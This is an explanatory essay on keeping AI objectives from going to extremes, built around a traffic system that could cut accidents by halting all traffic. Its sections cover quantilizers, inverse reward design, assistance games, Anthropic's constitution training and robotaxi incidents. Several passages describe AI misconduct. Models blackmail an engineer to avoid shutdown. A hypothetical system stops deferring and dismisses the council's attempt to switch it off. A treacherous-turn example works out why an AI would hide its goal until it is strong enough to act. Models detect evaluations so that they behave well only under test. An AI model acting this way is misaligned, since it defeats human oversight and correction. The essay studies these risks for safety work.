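| *q* | Average cut in accidents | Highest chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitate people) | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 14% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 18% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 22% | 1 in 100 |

The risk rises tenfold with each row. The first increase adds about 9 percentage points, and the last adds less than half that. Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher score with the same guarantee. If a method gives some plan a larger chance than *p*(*a*)/*q*, all the hidden harm might be in that plan. *When to use quantilization* points out that this is a problem for systems that maximise a mixture of score and ordinariness, because they still tend to settle on a single plan.

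### What the quantilizer's guarantee assumes

One chance in 1,000 is far too high if ruin means the death of everyone in the city, and that risk applies to each decision separately. A city that used the quantilizer once a day would have up to a 31% chance of ruin within a year.

Repeated decisions can also add up to a plan that nobody would propose. Suppose 20 roads lead into the city, and planners would close any one of them 1% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that considers each road separately will close all 20 and cut off the city, because closing a road gives the fewest accidents on it and closures are exactly the top 1% of proposals for each road. If planners decided about each road independently, the chance of their closing all 20 would be one in 10⁴⁰. A quantilizer that chose one plan for all 20 roads would raise that to at most one in 10³⁸. So the guarantee is only useful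 if each decision covers all the actions that could be harmful in combination, and developers would have to know in advance which decisions to combine.

Developers would also need evidence for the figure of one in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, they would have to draw about 300,000 plans from the base distribution and find no ruinous ones, and their reviewers would have to be able to recognise a ruinous plan.

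The proof also assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only be harm. *When to use quantilization* drops this assumption. If hidden harm has a known limit but hidden benefits do not, a designer may do better to maximise. If the hidden effects could be enormously good or enormously bad, only imitating people gives any guarantee. Ordinary plans may do a lot of hidden harm that their hidden benefits make up for. A quantilizer keeps only the plans with the fewest accidents, so it could keep the harm and lose the benefits. For example, it could discard a plan to open a new bus route, which adds traffic and a few accidents but may get hundreds of people to work.

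One objection to satisficing is that the easiest way to get a good-enough result may be to build a maximiser and leave the job to it. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer would rarely do this if people rarely do. That answer was stronger in 2015 than it is now, because buying an AI agent and telling it to cut accidents has become an ordinary thing for a city official to propose.

### Treating the objective as evidence

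A quantilizer still ranks plans by the stated objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the system treat a written reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and as good evidence only for the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive into lava if that is the shortest route. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests, so leaving lava out of the reward is not evidence that she is indifferent to it.

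To turn this into a calculation, they assume that the chance of Alice writing a particular reward is proportional to

exp(*β* × *V*)

where *V* is how good the resulting behaviour in her test environment would be by her true goal, and *β* is how competent she is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the reward she wrote to the goals she might have.

Suppose engineers test the traffic system in a simulator where it can only retime lights and every car completes its journey. There, the goals "few accidents" and "few accidents, and people get where they are going" produce the same behaviour. If the system later gains the power to stop cars, it should not treat the shorter goal as evidence that the engineers don't care whether people can travel.

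Doubt about its goal isn't enough to make the system cautious. Suppose it is 99% sure that only accidents matter. Immobilising every vehicle is worth 100 points if it is right and −1,000 if it is wrong, while retiming the lights is worth 5 points either way. Immobilising every vehicle is then worth an average of 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89 points, so a system that maximised the average would do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each option by the worst score it gets under any goal that is still plausible. By that standard, immobilising every vehicle is worth −1,000 points and retiming the lights is worth 5, so the robot would retime the lights.

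The robot's test maps were 5% lava, which had never appeared in training. It largely avoided the lava in the simple versions of the task and in a harder version where it had been given no way to recognise lava. It did worse when Alice's reward relied on software that sorted all terrain into the types she knew. The robot then had to work backwards from the sorted terrain, which made it harder to tell what it should be unsure about.

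Worst-case planning can also rule out good options, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Similarly, if the simulated city had no roundabouts, the traffic system might never build one. The designer also has to choose a reference point for the system to compare each option with, much like the baseline for an impact penalty, because the worst case depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key.

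### Reasons to ask, and reasons to stop asking

Russell and colleagues have built this idea into what they call an *assistance game*. A person and a machine share a goal, which is whatever the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The machine has to find out by watching and asking.

Suppose the traffic system is deciding whether to close the city centre to cars. It estimates a 70% chance that residents would value this at +10 and a 30% chance that they would value it at −20. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If it asks, and goes ahead only when the answer is yes, the plan is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. Even if the delay reduces this to 6, asking is much better. By the same reasoning, the system should let the council switch it off, since a councillor who tries to do so probably has information that the system lacks.

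But the system gains less by asking as its confidence rises. At 99% confidence, asking avoids an expected loss of only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, which is less than the loss from the delay. In this example, the system stops asking once its confidence exceeds 95%. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. The system defers in order to learn, so it has no reason to defer once it calculates that it has little left to learn.

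If the system is right about what residents want, they lose little when it stops asking. But it may be confident and wrong. Suppose every hypothesis it considers about residents' goals is some mixture of accidents, travel time and noise. None of these accounts for people who object to the closure because their elderly parents would stop having visitors. The system may treat their objections as mistakes, or as an odd preference about travel time, and further evidence could make it surer of whichever wrong hypothesis fits best. It could then treat the councillor's attempt to switch it off as another mistake. Turner and colleagues cite work by Ryan Carey showing that this kind of approach depends on the machine having the right model of human goals. They consider it an advantage of their own penalty that it doesn't depend on having the right model.

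Giving the system a wider range of hypotheses would help, but designers would have to think of objections like this one themselves or trust the system to think of them. A council also expects to be able to overrule its road engineers, even when they know more about roads, because it is answerable for the result. It probably wants the same authority over the system, which it wouldn't have if the system deferred only out of ignorance.

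### Written principles and the reasons for them

Developers of language models now describe the conduct they want in ordinary language. A document that Anthropic calls a constitution sets out how its model Claude should act and why. A city could write "keep people able to get about" without defining a journey, and a language model would understand that empty cars on a motorway don't count. This approach depends on whether training on such principles changes behaviour in situations that the training did not cover.

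Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often the resulting models sabotaged research, blackmailed someone or framed someone for a crime.

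They first generated thousands of dilemmas much like the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well, and trained on those. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they trained on transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The model behaved well in both sets of transcripts, so the further improvement came largely from the explanations.

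Another set of transcripts worked even better, although it resembled the test much less. In these, a *user* faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read) of this set cut misbehaviour to about zero, while the imitation dilemmas took about 85 million to cut it to 1%. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%.

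Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. None of the stories was written to be about blackmail, but training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

By analogy, training the traffic agent on conversations with a road engineer who is tempted to reclassify some injuries might work better than training it on a thousand simulated cities where it declines to close the roads. Training on the simulated cities could even do harm. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test, its test scores improved but its results in separate audits did not, so the test became a worse guide to the model's behaviour.

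Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model that Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the tests, though Kutasov and colleagues cannot rule out other situations where it would do harm. A developer who wanted to rely on written principles would have to show that the training carries over to the job in question.

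Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to game its rewards in training that encourages it. A city that trained its accident-minimiser by rewarding every fall in recorded accidents would be providing that kind of training. The reward would then conflict with the principles, and unlike with the quantilizer, there is no formula for how bad the result could be.

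### Asking permission before acting

The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve the system's plans before they are carried out. No official would approve "immobilise every vehicle", so this easily rules out obviously extreme solutions.

Checking every change is slow, though. If the system proposes 200 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, the city needs 50 hours of checking a day, or just over six full-time reviewers. Lindner and colleagues suggest saving effort by treating a high impact penalty as a signal to ask the designer rather than as a deduction from the score. They also describe earlier work in which a system starts with a set of features of the world it may change and asks a supervisor about others. The traffic system might retime lights freely but need permission to close a road.

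Approval is a much weaker safeguard when reviewers can't judge what a plan will do. A list of 4,000 speed limits doesn't look drastic, and nobody can tell from it which neighbourhoods will lose their bus service in three years. Legislators approved all the car-seat laws. Reviewers will often have to rely on the system's own forecast, and if the system gains from approval, it has an incentive to make that forecast attractive.

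Reviewers are also more likely to let a ruinous plan through if the system can revise it and resubmit it after each rejection. Suppose they catch 95% of ruinous plans, so that each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is then 64%. Reviewers could reduce this risk by stopping to investigate after the first ruinous proposal, instead of sending it back for changes.

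The developers could also reject every plan they don't understand. This is safe as long as rejecting a plan does no serious harm, but it rules out the plans for which the city most needs a system that knows more than its engineers. Testing plans in one district for three months would allow the city to use some of these, provided that any harm appears within that time and the city can reverse it.

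Reviewers would do better with a quantilizer than with a maximiser, because a quantilizer draws from plans that people might propose and doesn't search for one that will get past the reviewers. If it produces a ruinous plan at most once in 1,000 decisions and reviewers miss 5% of those plans, one gets through at most once in 20,000 decisions. But that figure assumes that reviewers spot ruinous plans that people propose as reliably as they spot other ruinous plans. People may propose such a plan because they can't see what is wrong with it, and reviewers may miss the flaw too.

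## How self-driving cars balance safety against movement

A self-driving car that never left its garage would hardly ever crash, but nobody would pay to ride in it. Every company that makes such cars therefore has to stop them from avoiding crashes by simply not moving, a small version of the immobilised city. Several companies now run robotaxis, or driverless taxis, on public roads. Their record is good evidence of whether developers can rule out a crude extreme, and of what still goes wrong after they do.

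### A formula for keeping a safe distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye proposed mathematical rules for careful driving, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims for a car that never causes an accident and allows for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It doesn't try to keep the car out of every accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with traffic on every side, can't stop the others from hitting it. Forbidding the car to get into that position, they wrote, "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

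The rules were meant to match what people already mean by careful driving while letting the car drive normally. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would be careful, but it would block traffic in most cities. The rules were also meant to let developers prove that a car follows them, because showing a very low death rate by driving would take billions of miles.

RSS formalises five pieces of common sense. Don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't assume that others will give way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The first is the simplest to turn into mathematics. Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during that moment. The smallest safe gap is

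*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *w* is the front car's speed, *ρ* is the response time and *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate while responding. The rear car will then brake at a rate of at least *b*, and the front car brakes at a rate of at most *B*.

Take two cars travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8, all in metres per second squared.

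| Term | What it measures | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| *vρ* | Distance the rear car covers while responding | 7.5 |
| ½*aρ*² | Extra distance if it is accelerating at the time | 0.25 |
| (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* | Its braking distance from its new speed of 16 m/s | 32 |
| −*w*² / 2*B* | The front car's braking distance, which gives the rear car extra room | −14.06 |
| *d* | Safe gap | 25.7 |

If the gap falls below *d*, the rear car must brake at a rate of at least *b* once the response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This ensures that it never hits the front car. Before any collision, the gap must first become unsafe, and at that moment it is still just long enough for the rear car to stop in time, because that is how the formula defines *d*. So the rear car either gets back to a safe gap or stops without a collision, and the same argument applies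 the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to prove that the rule prevents collisions along the lane.

The proof assumes that the front car never reverses or brakes harder than *B*, and that the rear car's sensors, software and brakes work. The RSS guarantee therefore covers only the car's decisions, so a car that fails to detect a lorry can follow every rule and still hit it.

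### A limit rather than a target

RSS constrains the driving policy, the part of the software that chooses manoeuvres for progress and comfort, by limiting how much the car may accelerate. Each nearby vehicle produces its own limit, and the car obeys the strictest. A car that is already 26 metres behind the one in front gains nothing by dropping back to 40. If the designers had designed the car to maximise the gap instead, a longer gap would always have scored better, and the car could have done best by staying parked.

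A parked car satisfies Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), so the driving policy has to supply the reason to move. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a formal logic of duties, describes it as combining an obligation to avoid aggressive driving with permission to drive assertively. An instruction to minimise traffic accidents does not include that permission.

A constraint can still stop traffic if its numbers are too strict. The table below changes one assumption at a time. It also shows how many cars an hour one lane can carry at 15 m/s if every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe gap.

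| Assumption | Safe gap (metres) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25.7 | 1,760 |
| Response takes 1 second | 38.1 | 1,250 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 15.0 | 2,700 |
| Front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 28.5 | 1,610 |
| Front car might stop instantly | 39.8 | 1,210 |

The last row makes the most cautious assumption possible about the front car, which reduces the lane's capacity by almost a third. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because it would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values. Society would then trade safety against movement by choosing a few numbers that anyone can look up and dispute.

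### Slower streets or smarter braking

Under its Vision Zero policy, Sweden accepts that people will make mistakes and tries to make those mistakes survivable. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the policy set a 2020 deadline for reaching zero. Speed bumps that slow traffic from 50 to 30 km/h can turn a pedestrian's death into a mild injury. At the lower speed, a steady 10 km drive takes 20 minutes instead of 12, which is the 66% increase in travel time mentioned earlier.

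That figure probably overstates the delay on a city journey, since drivers spend part of the journey waiting at lights whatever the speed limit is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also object that lower speeds reduce the number of cars a road can carry, but their formula gives little support for this. With the values in the first calculation, a lane of 5-metre cars carries about 1,800 cars an hour at 50 km/h and 1,880 at 30 km/h, because slower cars can drive closer together.

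Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose instead fitting ordinary cars with a version of RSS that brakes gently and early. Existing emergency braking acts only when a crash is a second or two away. It calculates that time from the difference between the cars' speeds, so it counts a car travelling 3 centimetres behind another at 36 km/h as safe if the front car is only very slightly slower. Emergency braking, combined with collision warnings, already prevents about 64% of front-to-rear crashes that cause injuries. The researchers estimate that their version would prevent roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes, assuming that it fails in no more than one dangerous situation in 100.

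Lower speeds protect a pedestrian no matter who makes the mistake, and a speed bump has no sensors that can fail. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) slows a car only when it is too close to something, so it delays traffic much less. But it protects people only from cars that use it, and only when those cars detect the danger.

### The crash record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the largest record of driverless travel. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, so the company has clearly ruled out the garage solution. Unlike the imaginary city system, Waymo had a strong financial incentive to do so, because it earns fares only when its cars move.

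Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same five areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The human figures come from police reports. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate, so a few more such crashes could noticeably change the percentage.

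The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of driverless Waymo cars and human drivers. Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*, they reviewed 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and counted 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

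Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is sceptical because robotaxi data is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The judgement about which incidents count is a weak point, but if the researchers had wrongly excluded as many Waymo crashes as they counted, the rate would still have been 37% below the human rate.

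A cautious car might also cause crashes by braking when the driver behind doesn't expect it. Teoh and colleagues found no sign of this overall. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second reduction is probably smaller because a car controls the gap in front of it much better than the gap behind.

However, crash rates don't include an ambulance that a robotaxi delays or a street that it blocks.

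### Cars that stopped

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened. The company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up. Some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars.

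This can happen quickly. Suppose, for example, that ten people can each answer two requests a minute. If 15 requests arrive every minute, nobody waits long. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are standing in the road and the next one will wait seven and a half minutes. The rule is sensible for a single car, but it fails when hundreds of cars send requests for the same reason at the same time. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, and such a jam is hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent.

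A larger stoppage followed in the Chinese city of Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis run by the internet company Baidu halted, some in the middle lane of a fast ring road. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into the traffic. Local media quoted in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours.

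The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule to stop where they were. It also reports that several drivers crashed into the back of the stationary cars. By September, Baidu had resumed a limited service in outlying districts but had still not published a cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

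These are the nearest real events to the immobilised city, although neither fleet stopped because a search had found that standing still gave the fewest accidents. In San Francisco, and apparently in Wuhan, the cars followed a fallback rule that people had written on the assumption that stopping is safe, which isn't true in the middle lane of a ring road. The harm might not appear in a count of the crashes that robotaxis *cause*, since people usually blame the driver behind. A draft Chinese standard, which 凤凰网 also describes, would require cars to handle a lost connection safely by themselves.

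### Cars that should have stopped

In other failures, cars moved when they should have stayed stopped. In late 2025, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car would stop for the bus, then drive on because its software determined that it might be in the bus's way.

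This looks more like a faulty objective than the stoppages do, because a reasonable aim overrode a more important one. But the car also misjudged the situation, since a school bus letting children off doesn't need anyone to move out of its way.

In April and May 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco area. According to the recall notice, quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the cars may have failed to recognise the zones, been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The first cause is an error of perception, but the second is closer to the traffic example, because a car that enters a closed lane to escape a hazard is trying to avoid a collision and giving too little weight to the people working there.

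In July 2026, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a pattern of interference with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) called this a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases". Developers could foresee fires and roadworks, but they had difficulty getting cars to recognise each one and respond correctly.

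Obeying a person directing traffic is harder still, because their signals may contradict the ordinary rules. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. A human driver would have remembered the officer. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo had promised updates to help its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". That helps when a car waits too long, but it is the wrong fix for a car that has just lost sight of a police officer.

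On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were carrying out a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this manoeuvre, police weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold the traffic back. Hogan was also confused the first time, but stayed behind the police because an officer swerving with flashing lights probably doesn't want to be passed.

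California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. As the company pointed out, the recent construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries. They would therefore have added nothing to its crash rate, and the regulator was acting on a danger that did not appear in the crash statistics.

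Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It paused freeway rides in May, recalled the cars in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The school-bus repair may not have worked either. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA is investigating the update and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was in place. Roadworks and bus stops vary more than the repairs allowed for. The software wasn't searching for a way round each new rule, as an optimiser would.

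Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. It had already finished the update for junctions where people direct the traffic, but was still working on one for closed freeway lanes. In the meantime, it is keeping its passengers off freeways, which prevents crashes there by not driving on them at all. This is tolerable because the cars can still use ordinary streets. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that people can still get to San Francisco's airport that way, but that it's "not a lot of fun".

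## What testing can and cannot show

A company that wants to show its cars are safe can drive them and count the failures. If there are none, the strength of the evidence depends on how far the cars drove and how closely the test resembled the conditions they will be used in.

### The rule of three

Suppose every trial has the same chance *p* of failing, and no trial affects another. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then

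(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testers usually want a clean record so long that an unsafe system would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The top of the fraction is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, the bottom is very close to −*p*, so

*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Two earlier figures come from this, the 300 simulated runs for a failure rate of 1% and the 300,000 plans for a rate of one in 100,000. Testing to 99% confidence instead of 95% takes 4.6/*p* trials, only about 50% more. But testing for a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials.

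The 95% is the chance that a fleet that fails at exactly the rate *p* would not pass the test. If 20 companies each tested such a fleet, on average one would pass by luck. People often misread the 95% as the chance that the system is safe.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, they took the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. Dividing 3 by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

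At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles, according to GlobalSpec. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 99% chance of driving that far without killing anyone, so covering that distance without a death is almost no evidence that a developer's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

Measuring the rates of more common events takes much less driving. The first two rates in this table are the human figures from Waymo's comparison, and the third is RAND's national figure.

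| Event | Human drivers, per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The distance needed rises to about 435 million miles if one death occurs during the test, and to about 580 million if two occur.

Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes longer still. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure for a 20% improvement as 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54.5 deaths over that distance, and cars that were 20% safer would cause about 43.6. A count of 43.6 typically varies by chance by its square root, 6.6. The difference between the two counts is 10.9, or 1.65 times that variation, which is just enough for 95% confidence. Even then, cars that really were 20% safer would pass the test only about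 half the time, because their count is as likely to be above 43.6 as below it.

*Automated Driving System Safety* objects that such estimates use the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method for driving records with up to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from a formula that works for zero deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that self-driving cars were safe before they went on sale. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered nearly 275 million miles, but they did so as a working taxi service, so the public shared the road with them while the evidence accumulated.

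### What the old miles prove about new software

The formula assumes that *p* stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and receives new software every six weeks, so that each version drives 30 million miles. If nobody dies, those miles alone show only that the version's rate is below 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate.

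Some of the miles driven before an update are still useful evidence. If engineers change only how the car responds to school buses, its record of braking on motorways is still good evidence about motorways. But someone has to judge that the change affected nothing else, and mileage can't establish that. If engineers are 95% sure that each update leaves the car at least as safe as before, and the updates are independent, they should be only about 60% sure that all of the next ten will.

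Banerjee and Chanda (2020) point out in *AI Failures* that developers have to test whether each new release breaks anything that used to work, and that this becomes harder when the system interacts with other companies' products. A retrained neural network is particularly hard to test because training can change many behaviours at once. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI similarly warns that the evidence behind its confidence in one generation of language models may not be enough for the next.

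Simulation helps because developers can run every new version through the same situations overnight and concentrate on dangerous moments. If a child runs out from between parked cars once every million miles, a test fleet would have to drive 3 billion miles to encounter this 3,000 times, but a simulator can run 3,000 cases in an afternoon. If the software avoids the child every time, its failure rate in that situation is probably below one in 1,000, or less than one such collision per billion miles.

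That conclusion depends on the figure of once per million miles and on the simulated children behaving like real ones. It covers only children who run out from between parked cars. Developers can add more situations, including every one their cars have met on the road, but the calculation gives no bound for situations nobody has thought to add. Kalra and Paddock suggested supplementing road tests with simulators, mathematical modelling and pilot studies.

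### Why extreme solutions escape tests

Enough testing will expose a loose wire that fails on one trip in 1,000, because the wire will fail about as often in a test as in use. Testing may miss an extreme solution, however, because the system may choose it only under conditions that exist in the real city and not in the test.

Testing may miss an extreme plan because the test gives the system no way to carry it out. If a simulated controller can only retime traffic lights, even a million clean runs would not show whether it would immobilise the city's vehicles if it could. The plan may also be too difficult for the system the developers tested but not for its successor. Similarly, in the merging experiment, the small networks joined the motorway, while the larger ones blocked the ramp.

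Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a third possibility, the *treacherous turn*. Suppose the traffic system aims to stop all traffic permanently and predicts that its developers would retrain it if they found out. While it is too weak to prevent retraining, it serves its objective best by retiming the lights and behaving well. Its good behaviour leads the developers to give it more control. Once they can no longer stop it, it has no reason to keep behaving well.

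In an invented example, a city has 36,500 accidents a year, and an AI could prevent them all by stopping the traffic. It has a 5% chance of success if it tries now and a 90% chance if it waits two years. Over the next 50 years, trying now would prevent an expected 91,000 accidents, while waiting would prevent about 1.6 million, so an AI whose objective covers the whole period has a reason to wait. If its objective covers only this year's accidents, waiting gains it nothing. It might still try to stop the traffic now, but the developers would probably catch it. Tests are therefore more informative when the AI's objective has a short horizon.

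More testing doesn't help if a system hides its plans perfectly. Suppose developers initially see a 1% chance that the system has a fault that appears in one test out of 1,000, and separately a 1% chance that it has a plan it will carry out only in the real city. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of the fault falls to about one in two million. The chance of the hidden plan is still 1%, because a system with such a plan would also have passed every test.

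Real concealment would probably be imperfect. If the system revealed its goal in one test out of 1,000, the same 10,000 tests would expose it as surely as they would expose the fault. The treacherous turn therefore requires a system that has a goal beyond the test, can detect when it is safe to act on that goal, and almost never reveals it otherwise. Researchers now have evidence on how well models can detect when they are being tested.

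### Models that suspect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, draws on the institute's tests of unreleased models. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

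A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that was equally suspicious everywhere could not use its suspicion to behave well only in tests. To do that, it would have to tell tests from real work. A study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, suggests that models often can. It compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they heed warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test cases, depending on the model, but in only 5% to 24% of real ones.

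Developers need more test runs if a model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave only when it didn't suspect a test, and that it suspects a test in 96% of runs. Only the other 4% could reveal misbehaviour, so developers who thought 300 clean runs were enough would need 7,500 to get 300 in which the model suspected nothing. They would also have to assume that the model says when it suspects a test, and that the 4% resemble real use.

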